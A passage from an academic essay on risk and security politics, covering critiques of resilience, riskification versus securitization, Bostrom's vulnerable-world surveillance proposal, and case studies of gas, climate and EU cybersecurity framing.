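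Many of these critics call resilience neoliberal, meaning that it favors markets and individual responsibility over protection by the state. In *Governing Through Failure and Denial*, Joseph (2016) finds that the EU, the World Bank, Britain's Department for International Development and other international bodies argue that the world is too complex to predict or control, and that many past interventions have failed. They conclude that poor states, communities and individuals must learn to cope for themselves. Donors can thus cite their own failures to deny that they are able, or obliged, to do more.

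Joseph draws on Foucault's concept of governmentality, a form of rule that works by getting people to govern themselves. For example, a donor might get a village to prepare for floods by paying for training, measuring the results and praising the village for relying on itself, rather than by ordering it to prepare. Joseph accepts that this offers people real opportunities in everyday life, but he thinks that in exchange they lose influence over the larger causes of their problems.

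In *Resilient life*, Evans and Reid (2014) are much harsher. They call resilience "a neo-liberal deceit" that takes away the autonomy of endangered people and reduces the purpose of human life to survival. In a review of the book, Frauts explains that they trace the idea to ecology and biology, in which living systems often survive by adapting to their environment rather than securing themselves against it. When governments apply this to people, believing in security starts to look like a risk. Evans and Reid call the result "insecurity by design".

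The criticism makes little sense for a supervolcano, since nobody can remove the cause. It makes more sense for climate change, but even there some warming is already unavoidable, and people who refused to adapt would be worse off. The serious version of the charge is that governments pursue resilience instead of cutting emissions. Policy documents are good evidence of what donors recommend, but not of whether people who get flood radios then demand less from polluters. They might demand more, since a village that has organized to deal with floods may find it easier to organize a protest.

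In *From Defense to Resilience*, Corry (2014) replies to these critics from within critical security studies. He accepts that resilience is part of a neoliberal security regime, but argues that his colleagues treat governmentality as a single global form of power when it should be a method for examining particular cases. In his view, resilience can also be part of a strategy that manages uncertainty about global environmental risks and directly challenges neoliberal ideas. He adds that resilience has its own problems but may avoid some faults of defense, such as dividing the world into us and them, relying on exceptional measures and thinking only about the short term.

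Food reserves are a good test of Corry's argument. One government might tell every household to store two weeks of food. Another might buy grain every year and promise to distribute it according to need after a disaster. Both would build resilience, but the public reserve requires taxes, planning and interference in the grain market, which neoliberals tend to dislike. Mykhnenko (2016), in *Resilience*, calls resilience a somewhat "elastic" political agenda. Joseph himself allows that critics may have tied it to neoliberalism too readily. It is probably more useful to ask who pays for a particular program and who has to do the work.

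### Who creates the danger and who bears it

The formula that multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure has no term for who created the hazard or who profits from it. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 percent chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year, whether the dead would be the plant's shareholders or poor families who live next to it and had no say in where it was built. A global total for "humanity" can hide the kind of differences that Hobson and Corry worry about.

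Companies can hide these differences on purpose when they write the risk assessments themselves. Griffin and Fornasari (2025), in *Risky business?*, examine two EU laws that require companies to assess their own risks. The Digital Services Act of 2022 makes the largest online platforms assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, and a 2024 directive makes large companies look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. Neither law is about global catastrophe, but both let companies describe the dangers they create. Griffin and Fornasari report that the first assessments by companies such as Google and Meta heavily emphasized "bad actors" who misuse the platforms. The companies could instead have asked how much abuse results from how they design their services and how much they spend on safety.

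Similarly, a clothing company may write decent working conditions into its supply contracts while insisting on prices and deadlines that make those conditions impossible. When an inspector finds a violation, the company can blame the supplier. Griffin and Fornasari also expect regulators to concentrate on procedure, because it is easier to prove that a company skipped an assessment than that its measures were unreasonable. The first enforcement decision on these assessments concerned TikTok, which had launched a new service in the EU without producing one.

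The laws are recent, so much of this is prediction. Once a company has publicly stated what it considers a risk, journalists and campaigners can attack that statement more easily than they could an internal memo. Griffin and Fornasari say less about this benefit of the assessments.

Writers on catastrophic technology can obscure responsibility without any commercial motive. Cremer and Kemp argue that many of them treat dangerous inventions as more or less inevitable, and so pay little attention to who is building them and why. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques, and research seems to have declined afterward. This shows that governments can give up a technology, though perhaps they would not give up one they thought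 would win a war.

### Emergencies and risk conflicts

Emergency framing also shuts down debate, often faster. Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to a crisis by reasserting their authority. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, with its wide powers of surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. The powers might have done harm, or badly prepared governments might have been more likely to use them, but neither explanation supports the idea that suspending debate saves lives.

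Methmann and Rothe give critics of risk management another reason to be careful about raising alarm. If they are right that apocalyptic language leads to technical measures, campaigners who respond to carbon markets with even more frightening warnings may help to create more of them.

Ulrich Beck thought that conflicts over risk could make politics livelier. Industrial hazards come from decisions, and experts often disagree about the hazards, so people who previously had no say in a company's decisions start to contest them through protests, boycotts and the courts. Beck called this subpolitics, because it happens outside parliaments and parties. One of his examples was the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy that Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic in 1995 with the British government's approval. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy, German drivers boycotted Shell's filling stations,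 and Shell gave up the plan.

Engineers and officials had considered the question settled, but the public reopened it because it concerned a risk. This is a good reply to the claim that risk language must end political argument. The argument may still be poorly informed, though, and Greenpeace later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the oil left on board. Beck's reply is also less reassuring about dangers that are hard to photograph. Few people would boycott a company over the list of genetic sequences it uses to screen DNA orders, and specialists usually decide such matters when nobody protests.

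### Risk management as such and risk management in practice

Risk management can identify the people who create a danger. Insurers do this when they charge reckless drivers more. The Rio Declaration, which contains the weak version of the precautionary principle, also says that polluters should in principle bear the cost of pollution. A government could easily add columns to its risk register for who causes each danger, who profits from it and who would probably die. If it leaves them out, the fault lies in how it practices risk management. The same is true if its resilience program requires nothing of polluters.

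Risk management requires some dependence on experts. A vote can't establish how often supervolcanoes erupt, and most citizens will have to trust someone else's estimate. But the person who makes the estimate doesn't also have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A deeper objection, which better practice might not remove, is that officials who start with risk management may have already assumed the answer to the most important political question, whether to do the thing at all. Griffin and Fornasari point out that managing an activity's risks makes sense only if the activity is worth doing or will go on regardless. Van Den Meerssche and Gordon (2020), in *‘A new normative architecture’*, describe a related change at the World Bank. As the bank moved into criminal justice reform, risk management displaced an older kind of legal reasoning that treated the law as a set of prohibitions. Roughly,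 staff went from asking whether the bank was allowed to do something to asking how much risk it was willing to take.

The same change could be dangerous with a catastrophic technology. Governments have banned biological weapons outright. If officials instead set an acceptable level of risk, a country could argue that its small, well-guarded arsenal fell below that level, and its rivals could argue the same about theirs. A ban may protect people better partly because officials don't reassess it every year. Risk managers can recommend a ban, as Downer sometimes would, but only if they are willing to stop looking for a safe way to continue. The objection matters most for dangers that people could refuse to create.

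## The case against a sharp distinction

In 2020 William Clapton, who teaches international relations at UNSW Sydney, argued that leaders can justify exceptional measures by pointing to a risk as readily as by pointing to a threat. Most supporters and critics of risk management assume that it works through ordinary laws and routine programs, though they disagree about whether this is good. If Clapton is right, people who prefer riskification because it leaves the rules alone may find that it doesn't always do so.

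### Uncertainty as a reason for emergency powers

Clapton's two cases come from Donald Trump's first term. On January 27, 2017, a week after taking office, Trump barred most citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days. The order took effect immediately, and border officers detained people who had boarded their flights with valid visas.

The argument for the ban went roughly like this:

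1. War and unrest in these countries made it hard to check who their citizens were.
2. Officials therefore couldn't tell which travelers were dangerous.
3. One mistake could cost many American lives.
4. The government should therefore keep everyone out until officials could tell.

This argument doesn't require a known plot or attacker. Trump had reasoned the same way as a candidate in December 2015, when he wanted to exclude all Muslims until the country's representatives could "figure out what is going on". Clapton reads the uncertainty as Trump's justification, though admitting such uncertainty would normally weaken a leader's case for special powers against a threat.

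The second case began as a budget dispute. Trump wanted 5.7 billion dollars for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress approved 1.375 billion for barriers. On February 15, 2019, he declared a national emergency so he could build the wall with money Congress had approved for military construction. Border agents had caught about 400,000 people crossing in the previous fiscal year, compared with 1.6 million in 2000, so the official figures gave little sign of a sudden attack. But the figures left out everyone the agents had missed, and nobody knew who those people were or what they carried. Supporters of the wall could treat this gap as a reason to build it. Corry's typology would also class an unguarded stretch of border as a risk, because it is a condition that makes harm possible. Trump himself told reporters that he "didn't need to do this" but would rather build the wall faster.

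Clapton still distinguishes risks from threats in two ways. Leaders who invoke a threat claim to be certain about it and justify action by present conditions, while leaders who invoke a risk admit to being uncertain and justify action by a possible future. Both differences concern the reasons that leaders give, so we can't infer from them how drastic the measures will be. In a 2022 book on the same two cases, Clapton calls his framework "riskisation" and examines how the administration's picture of risky people depended on race and gender.

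Neither case is a pure example of risk, though. Trump's emergency declaration described a crisis that already existed, and he often spoke of an invasion. It is also debatable whether the travel ban was exceptional. In *Trump's New Travel Ban Is Standard Security Policy*, Carafano (2017) defended a later version, arguing that the United States had taken a "risk-based" approach to travel since September 11. American law gives presidents broad power to exclude foreigners, and the Supreme Court upheld that version in 2018 by five votes to four. The wall is better evidence for Clapton, because Trump declared an emergency to get money that Congress had just refused him.

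### Precaution against terrorism

Other scholars had made a similar argument about the response to September 11. In *Governing terrorism through risk*, Aradau and van Munster (2007) begin by disagreeing with Ulrich Beck, who thought that terrorism had become impossible to calculate or insure against. They point out that people went on insuring against it. American insurers asked for help after the attacks, and in 2002 Congress promised to cover part of their losses until a private market recovered. Congress has since extended that promise several times. Aradau and van Munster are interested in how governments manage a danger that those same governments describe as unmanageable.

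Aradau and van Munster argue that governments added precaution to the older methods of insurance. The idea came from German environmental law of the early 1970s, and by 2002 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, was saying that responsible policymakers operate on the precautionary principle. Insurance allows for some losses, but Aradau and van Munster find four stricter ideas in precaution against terrorism: no level of risk is acceptable, officials should plan for the worst case, people who oppose action must show that it is unnecessary, and compensating victims afterward is not enough because the damage would be serious and irreversible.

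These ideas can support drastic measures, which Aradau and van Munster say include preemptive war, indefinite detention and mass surveillance. After September 11, for example, Britain allowed its home secretary to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if the government couldn't deport them. The home secretary needed only a reasonable suspicion that someone was a terrorist, whereas a criminal court has to establish what the person did. To do this, the government had to declare a public emergency and opt out of part of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the measure was exceptional in the strict sense. In 2004 Britain's highest court ruled that the law was incompatible with human rights.

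Surveillance spreads for a related reason. A terrorist may not fit any risk profile. Aradau and van Munster cite the risk analyst Gordon Woo on suspects whose commitment to the cause comes and goes unpredictably. Officials who can't say which group the next attacker will come from, and who consider no risk acceptable, have a reason to watch everyone.

An essay on E-International Relations, a website that publishes work by scholars and students, goes further and claims that preemptive security presupposes exceptional powers, because uncertainty about the danger becomes the reason to act. This goes too far. Airport staff screen every passenger's luggage without evidence against any of them, but they do so under ordinary laws, and hardly anyone regards the screening as an emergency measure.

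The institutions around a policy may make more difference than the idea of precaution itself. Stern, in *Precaution against Terrorism*, notes that the United States had a mechanism for reviewing precautionary measures against health and environmental risks, but none for counterterrorism. An agency that wanted to restrict a chemical had to consider what new risks the restriction might create, such as the use of a more dangerous substitute. Officials who wanted to detain suspects faced no equivalent review, even though detention might anger the communities whose help the police needed. If Stern is right, the same precautionary reasoning led to cautious regulation in one field and drastic measures in the other partly because only the first had such a review.

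Emergency and management can also follow one another, as they did in Afghanistan. The United States and its allies invaded in October 2001 and removed the Taliban government within about two months. They then spent almost 20 years trying to build courts, a police force and an army, so that the country would not shelter terrorists again. Shahar Hameiri and Lee Jones describe a broader form of this management in their book *Governing Borderless Threats*. Hameiri explains on the academic blog Progress in Political Economy that powerful governments now mainly handle cross-border dangers by trying to change how other states and societies operate, for example by strengthening border agencies in countries that asylum seekers pass through.

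The state-building in Afghanistan fits Corry's model awkwardly. A defender of the model could fairly say that the sequence needs both concepts, since the invasion was securitization and the state-building was riskification. But Corry expects people who riskify an issue to look for weaknesses in whatever they want to protect. Western governments wanted to protect their own citizens by reforming another country, which they could do only because they had invaded it.

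### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

The objection becomes more serious when almost everyone shares the condition that makes a catastrophe possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and gray ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

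Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, but the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 could not have known that. If bombs had been easy to make, banning research would only have delayed the discovery, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world.

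Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

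The black ball could take several forms, and they call for different remedies.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent devastation |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Preventive policing, and global governance if some states refuse to police |
| Powerful states have strong incentives to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
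| Many people profit from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than expected | Global governance, with penalties for polluters |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, as long as nobody less careful follows |

Bostrom considers four general ways to protect a vulnerable world. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would use a black-ball weapon. Suppose also that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is unknown, and is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. The chance that 8,000 attackers are enough is log₁₀(8,000) ÷ 4, or about 98 percent. If a worldwide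 campaign for tolerance halved their number, the chance would still be log₁₀(4,000) ÷ 4, or 90 percent. Bostrom's own rough estimate is that halving the number would reduce this kind of risk by 5 or 10 percent.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and its cameras and microphones record constantly. Software analyzes the recordings and passes anything suspicious to "freedom officers", who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at 140 dollars per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output.

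The argument about timing leads most directly from conditions to surveillance. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments could then have hours or days to respond, but they would need years to build the surveillance system. Bostrom concludes that they would have to build it before anyone had identified a specific threat, though they might leave it mostly switched off. In this argument, the possibility of such a threat is enough to justify the system.

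Bostrom also considers jailing people in advance, for example when someone seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city, based on unreliable indicators. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The actual ratio might be higher. If a system caught all 8,000 plotters and wrongly accused only one in a thousand other people, it would accuse about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter.

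Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots, and suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it. His suggested first steps are modest, including background checks for some laboratory workers, stricter checks on customers in the biotechnology industry and better air filters.

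Bostrom does say that the hypothesis is a reason to develop stronger surveillance and global governance, and that general protection may require fundamental changes of this kind. Cremer and Kemp therefore think readers should not dismiss the proposal as a thought experiment. They point out that Bostrom published it in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk that had more than 2.5 million views. This is a reasonable criticism of how he presented the idea, but Bostrom says fairly clearly that he wants officials to take the possibility seriously and does not yet want them to act on it.

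The Panopticon has most of the features of riskification. It addresses a condition, the spread of destructive abilities, and it would change the society it protects and have no natural end. Yet few emergency measures have been so intrusive. Hobson and Corry fear this kind of politics when they warn of total risk-security. It differs somewhat from the kind Clapton describes, because a parliament could introduce freedom tags by passing an ordinary law. Bostrom's example suggests that routine measures can be more drastic than exceptional ones, which is a different problem for anyone who hopes that avoiding emergencies will protect freedom.

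### How risk tools find suspects

Officials who manage risks are supposed to address underlying conditions, but in practice their tools may keep pointing them to particular suspects. In a study included in Aanonsen's doctoral thesis, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), Aanonsen and Rita Augestad Knudsen compare two such tools. One is EINSTEIN, which the US government introduced in 2003 to detect intruders in federal agencies' computer networks. The other is the set of risk assessments in Prevent, the part of Britain's counterterrorism strategy that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists.

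Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen worked from government guidance, privacy assessments, audits, press reports and earlier research. For each system, they examined what it treated as normal, what it looked for, and at what stage someone decided that a person or piece of data was a threat.

In Prevent, teachers, doctors and other public employees report people they suspect are becoming radicalized. Officials assessed these people using a list of 22 factors, including "a desire for excitement and adventure" and "being at a transitional time of life". Britain's prison and probation service had drawn up the list by studying convicted terrorists, but Prevent applied it to people who had mostly committed no crime. Almost 7,000 people entered the system in the year to 2023, and about 63 percent were under 20. Many ordinary teenagers want excitement and are at a transitional time of life, so the list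 could easily make harmless people look dangerous. Researchers find it hard to check how often this happens, because very few people become terrorists and outsiders can't usually see the data.

An early version of EINSTEIN worked in a similar way. It compared network traffic with the signatures of known attacks and produced about 30,000 alerts on a typical day, each of which an employee had to evaluate. From about 2013 its developers also tried anomaly detection, in which software learns the usual pattern of traffic and flags departures from it. This method does not require a description of an attack in advance, and staff decide after the alert whether the anomaly is a threat.

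Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen call the first approach "meaning-making", because officials decide what danger looks like and then search for matches. They call the second "sense-making", because the idea of the danger forms only as data come in. They conclude that in both cases the tools help produce the threats officials act on, and that this production of insecurity "has little to do with real or imagined risk".

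The last part of that conclusion is too strong. In 2020 the American government discovered that hackers had entered its networks through software made by SolarWinds. The hackers were there even though EINSTEIN had failed to detect them. A more careful conclusion is that tools affect which people and events officials treat as threats, and that these may not be the dangerous ones.

Prevent is still a problem for a sharp distinction because it began with a condition, people's vulnerability to radicalization, and ended with a file on a particular teenager. The program's wording later shifted toward the individual too. After a 2023 review criticized the program for paying too much attention to vulnerability and too little to individuals' agency, the government replaced "vulnerability" with "susceptibility". However, Prevent gives less support to Clapton's claim about exceptional measures. A successful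 referral usually leads to a series of meetings, which may be unwelcome or unfair but don't require anyone to suspend the law.

### Ideal types and mixed cases

Corry's defenders can accept that real policies mix risk and threat, and treat the two concepts as ideal types, the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified models that real cases resemble to different degrees. Economists similarly use perfect competition and monopoly to analyze markets that are neither. Someone who says that Afghanistan went from emergency to management, or that Trump described an uncertain danger as a present crisis, is already using two concepts and would find it harder to describe the mixture with only one.

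Corry also reads some cases that seem to combine risk with exceptional measures as ordinary securitization. Trump's travel ban could be read this way. Trump wanted to protect the nation from outsiders, and the ban required almost nothing of American society itself. It didn't involve much risk assessment either. The University of Birmingham's *Trump's Immigration Ban* explains that states are expected under refugee law to distinguish between people who pose a security risk and those who don't, whereas the ban excluded whole nationalities without assessing individuals. On this view, Trump used the language of uncertainty to make a securitizing move.

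Clapton could answer that precaution doesn't require individual assessments. The argument for the ban was that officials couldn't make reliable ones. An environmental regulator who bans a group of chemicals before testing each one is also taking a precaution, and few people would say the regulator had securitized the chemicals.

The defense is reasonable as long as evidence could prove it wrong. If Corry's supporters call a measure securitization whenever it breaks the rules, then riskification can never lead to exceptional measures, by definition. They need to classify the reasons for a measure without looking at the measure. One group of researchers could read a hundred official requests for new powers, with the proposed powers removed, and sort them by whether the speaker pointed to an attacker or to a condition. Another group could judge whether each proposed power broke an existing rule.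 Suppose each kind of reason appeared in 50 requests. If 30 of the requests about attackers and 5 of those about conditions involved breaking a rule, the ideal types would help predict what leaders will ask for. If the figures were 30 and 28, the types would only describe two ways of talking.

A single clear enough case could also count against the defense. The British detentions come close, but the government said it faced an actual emergency as well as uncertain suspects. In a clearer case, no one would know of a plot, but a parliament would suspend the right to a trial because a new technology had made mass murder easy. Police could then jail people on a 1 percent suspicion.

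## Whether the framing changes policy: evidence from energy, climate and cybersecurity

The closest thing to such a test is a small set of case studies, many of them about European governments. Researchers read what officials say about a danger, judge whether officials describe it as a threat or a risk, and compare that description with what they do. The studies bear on whether the way leaders present a danger affects the measures they take, and whether leaders who present a danger as a risk continue to do so. The second question matters because riskification offers little protection against emergency politics if leaders usually start calling a risk a threat after the first serious incident.

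### Gas supplies in Britain and Poland

Judge and Maltby studied how British and Polish governments described their gas supplies up to 2015. They read white papers, security strategies, official reports and ministers' speeches, and examined who owned and regulated the gas industry. Disputes between Russia and Ukraine interrupted deliveries to Europe in January 2006 and January 2009, so Judge and Maltby could compare how the two governments responded to the same events.

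In 2003 Britain still produced as much gas as it used, but by 2014 it imported 45 percent. Its governments stayed calm. A 2007 white paper stated that imports were "not in themselves a threat to security of supply", though they brought new risks. Officials reported on these risks regularly and left private companies to build pipelines and terminals for liquefied gas. They refused to create a strategic gas reserve, which they thought would be expensive and might discourage private investment. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, they ran a stress test and told parliament that British supplies would hold even if Russia sent Europe no gas for a whole winter. There were a few exceptions. A 2009 report by the Labour politician Malcolm Wicks treated dependence on imports as a matter of "geopolitical security", and the Conservatives warned of major threats before the 2010 election but dropped this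 language once in government.

Poland's foreign minister said in 2005 that the horizon was "fortunately clear of any threats". The following January, Polish gas imports from Russia fell by a third. Within weeks Poland proposed a treaty under which EU and NATO members would help each other in an energy emergency. Its 2007 national security strategy called reliance on a single source of oil and gas "the greatest external threat to our security". Later governments made similar claims. They also kept control of the main gas companies, were slow to apply EU rules that would have opened the market, and looked for other suppliers.

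Judge and Maltby classify the British case as riskification and the Polish one as securitization. Policy matches the framing in both countries, but much of this policy predates the framing, which weakens the evidence that framing changes policy. Britain had sold its state energy companies and closed its energy department by 1992, while the Polish state had run the gas industry since communist times. Judge and Maltby argue that each way of running the industry made one kind of security language more likely. A British minister who declared gas an existential threat would have had few means of acting on it and would have had to admit that the market might fail. A Polish minister already controlled the importer and the pipelines, and could cite a foreign threat to justify keeping that control. If that is right, the framing follows from the institutions, and another government could not get Britain's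 policies by adopting its language.

Institutions explain the difference between Poland and Britain better than the timing of Poland's alarm. The Polish state owned the gas industry in both 2005 and 2006, yet its leaders went from seeing no threats to seeing an existential one in little more than a year. The obvious explanation is that Russia's deliveries had fallen. Exposure mattered too, since Russia supplied about three quarters of Poland's gas, while Britain depended much more on Norway. But Poland burned mostly coal, and Russian gas provided only about a tenth of the energy it used. Poland's long and painful history with Russia probably helped make this modest dependence seem like a threat to the nation.

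The threat from Russia also suited Polish trade unions and large energy companies, which opposed a more open market for their own reasons and may have influenced the government more than Russia did. The framing could have made a bigger difference where Poland wanted something new, but it mostly failed there. Other governments did not accept its proposed treaty. In 2014 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, proposed a European energy union with joint gas purchases. The EU adopted the name but agreed only to consider voluntary joint buying, during a crisis, by countries that relied on one supplier. In the Copenhagen School's terms, Polish leaders persuaded their domestic audience but not the one in Brussels.

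Scholars disagree about whether the European Commission was riskifying or securitizing energy in the same period. Dekeyrel (2023), in *European Union Energy Policy in the 21st Century*, argues that the Commission had presented dependence on imports as a risk since the early 2000s, and that member states accepted this and adopted precautions. A summary of research at the Graduate Institute in Geneva describes attempts at securitization that large member states, above all Germany, resisted. The results were agreements for neighboring countries to share gas and new powers for the Commission to collect and distribute information. Dekeyrel interprets this as successful riskification, while in the Geneva account these measures are what remained of a failed securitization. Corry's reading of climate politics is ambiguous in the same way, and the measures alone don't show which interpretation is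 right in either case.

### Climate change in four countries

*Klimakämpfe* (von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann, 2016), which compares the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey, separates two things that the gas study combines: whether people describe a danger as a threat or a risk, and who or what they say is in danger. It distinguishes six possible framings of climate change, since speakers may describe either a threat or a risk to a territory, to individuals or to the whole planet. For example, a general who says that droughts abroad will draw the army into wars is describing a territorial threat, while an aid worker who lists the farmers most likely to lose their harvests is describing an individual risk.

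Von Lucke and colleagues analyzed 574 parliamentary debates, almost half of them American, and documents from campaign groups, covering 1990 to 2014. They also conducted an average of 20 to 25 interviews per country. They count securitization as successful if it leads to policies that people would not otherwise have accepted as legitimate, even if nobody breaks a rule. This is a much lower standard than the Copenhagen School's, and Corry would class many of their successes as riskification or ordinary politics.

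The American debate grew quickly in 2007, when CNA, a research organization with close links to the military, described climate change as a serious threat to national security. Other think tanks took up the argument. They believed it, but they also hoped that military officers, whom they knew Americans trusted, could convince conservatives who would not listen to environmentalists. Groups such as Greenpeace informally agreed to stay in the background so that the argument would not look partisan. Congress then considered many bills that described climate change as a security problem, but passed no general climate law. The navy, however, set up a climate task force, the CIA opened a climate center, and the Pentagon began to plan for threatened bases and more disaster relief.

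In Germany, climate scientists, churches, environmental groups and aid organizations led the debate. They mostly spoke of threats to vulnerable people, and the government responded with emissions cuts, development aid and climate diplomacy. The armed forces took up the subject only hesitantly. Mexican politicians and campaigners spoke less about security, and when they did, they usually described a risk to individuals. Mexico passed a general climate law in 2012. Turkish politicians rarely treated climate change as a security matter, and the parliament stated in 2007 that the country had not yet reached the point of real danger.

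| Country | Main framing, 1990–2014 | Measures that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Threat to the state | Military planning and adaptation |
| Germany | Threat to individuals, with more talk of risk from the late 2000s | Emissions cuts, climate diplomacy and development aid |
| Mexico | Risk to individuals, less intense | Emissions policy and protection of the population |
| Turkey | Little security framing | Little climate policy |

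Whether speakers talked of threats or risks explains surprisingly little of this. Americans and Germans both spoke mostly of threats but chose different measures, while Germany and Mexico both adopted emissions policies although Mexicans spoke more of risk. The measures matched more closely whom or what speakers wanted to protect. The armed forces adapted where the concern was the state, while governments paid more attention to emissions and vulnerable people where the concern was individuals. People who argue over whether to call a catastrophe a threat or a risk may therefore pay too little attention to this referent object, the part of security language Sears most wanted to change.

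The American case is some evidence that framing has an effect of its own. Many of the think tanks had also hoped to open the debate to emissions cuts, but they mainly got military adaptation, which was easier to fit into defense planning. Their argument may have determined which officials listened, and those officials acted within their powers. But Congress might have rejected the climate bills however the problem was framed.

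The choice of countries makes the comparison less conclusive. Diez (2016), in *The Securitisation of Climate Change*, describes Germany and Mexico as climate vanguards and the United States and Turkey as laggards. The researchers knew before they started that the policies differed, and could almost certainly find some difference in language to match. Comparing Germany with the United States does rule out two other explanations, since both were rich and about equally exposed to climate damage. But Germany also had an influential Green party, and its move to renewable energy was mostly a reaction to the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima. DFG's *Die Versicherheitlichung von Klimawandel*, the German funding agency's summary of the project, is suitably cautious and says only that the German framing "facilitated" emissions measures.

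In Mexico, the policy may have shaped the framing. Politicians there had treated climate change as a question of sustainable development for years before anyone seriously tried to securitize it, and von Lucke and colleagues suggest that this made a stronger security argument unnecessary. When the British embassy and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, began trying to introduce one in 2008, Mexico's foreign ministry took it as criticism of the country's own security policy. RUSI's final report was not released for six months, until a new government took office.

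Von Lucke and colleagues think Turkey badly needed someone to securitize climate change, because a security argument could open a debate that hardly existed. Many securitization scholars would dislike this conclusion. Their view is plausible, since security arguments helped put climate change on the agenda in Germany and the United States. But their account of Turkey shows that a security argument can also keep a subject off the agenda. They call Turkish leaders' insistence on economic growth and a secure energy supply a "counter-securitisation" because it left little room for the climate. A campaigner who warned of climate threats would have been competing with a security claim that the government already accepted.

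### Soldiers as risk managers

Evidence from France suggests that riskification does not always keep the armed forces out of a problem, although people who prefer it often assume it does because there is no enemy to fight. *Preparing the French military to a warming world* (Estève, 2021) analyzes what French military actors said about climate change from 2015, when Paris hosted the UN conference that produced the Paris Agreement. Officers began to describe familiar subjects such as migration and armed conflict as effects of a warming climate, which made them seem more urgent. They also adopted a risk-based approach to preventing the security effects of climate change. Because the possible effects were so uncertain, almost anything could count as one, and the military discussion of climate grew to include terrorism and illegal fishing.

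Estève concludes that both ways of speaking helped make military solutions seem legitimate and gave the armed forces more scope to intervene. This supports the worry that the scope of riskification is hard to limit. A list of climate risks gave the armed forces a reason to take an interest in fisheries, while a threat to French territory would have given them only one task. The study is about what military actors said, though, so it is better evidence of their ambitions than of where France deployed its forces.

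The practical measures have been fairly mild. The French Ministry of Armed Forces set up a defense and climate observatory in 2016 and adopted a climate and defense strategy in 2022. The strategy prioritizes anticipating and adapting to the effects of climate change, and commits the ministry to contributing to national and European emissions targets. The ministry also reports that it has cut emissions from its buildings and other infrastructure by 33 percent since 2010. The new framing can't explain all of this. Estève's *The French Armed Forces and Climate Change* describes earlier efforts to make the army's equipment and procedures greener, which peaked in 2008. RUSI's *Climate Change and the French Armed Forces* also finds that French security doctrine mentioned climate change in 2008, although the paper treats 2015 as the turning point.

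People spoke of risk in both the French and Mexican cases, but they had different jobs. Mexican members of parliament who worried about poor families supported laws to protect them, while French officers who worried about climate risks found more work for the armed forces. Judge and Maltby found something similar for gas, where existing institutions strongly influenced what a framing led to.

The focus on the state has also lasted. Germanwatch's *Climate Change as a Threat to Security* (2026) analyzed national security, foreign policy and defense documents and climate risk assessments from Germany, Britain, Norway, the Philippines, Kenya and Vanuatu, as well as statements from bodies such as NATO and the African Union. Climate change is now firmly established in these documents, but they still mostly concern the stability of states. This is to be expected of security strategies, and a study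 of aid organizations might have had a different result. Still, if the referent object influences the measures, treating climate change as a threat or a risk to the state is likely to lead to more planning for instability and less attention to what causes it.

### From risk to threat in EU cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a better case for studying whether a risk framing lasts, because the EU started with a clear one and revised it a few years later. A 2022 study in *European Security* compares the EU's cybersecurity strategies of 2013 and 2020, along with its general security strategies of 2015 and 2020. The researcher read the documents closely, counted words associated with each framing, and interviewed 13 cybersecurity experts from national agencies and EU bodies.

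In the 2013 strategy, the source of a failure was almost secondary. Its introduction listed criminals, terrorists and hostile states together with natural disasters and honest mistakes, and its aim was to make Europe's online environment the safest in the world. The introduction to the 2020 strategy mentioned only malicious attacks. The Commission now proposed a "cyber shield" of linked monitoring centers, a joint unit of experts who could help a country under attack, and a policy for deterring hostile states. Ten of the 13 interviewees said the EU had come to focus more on attackers.

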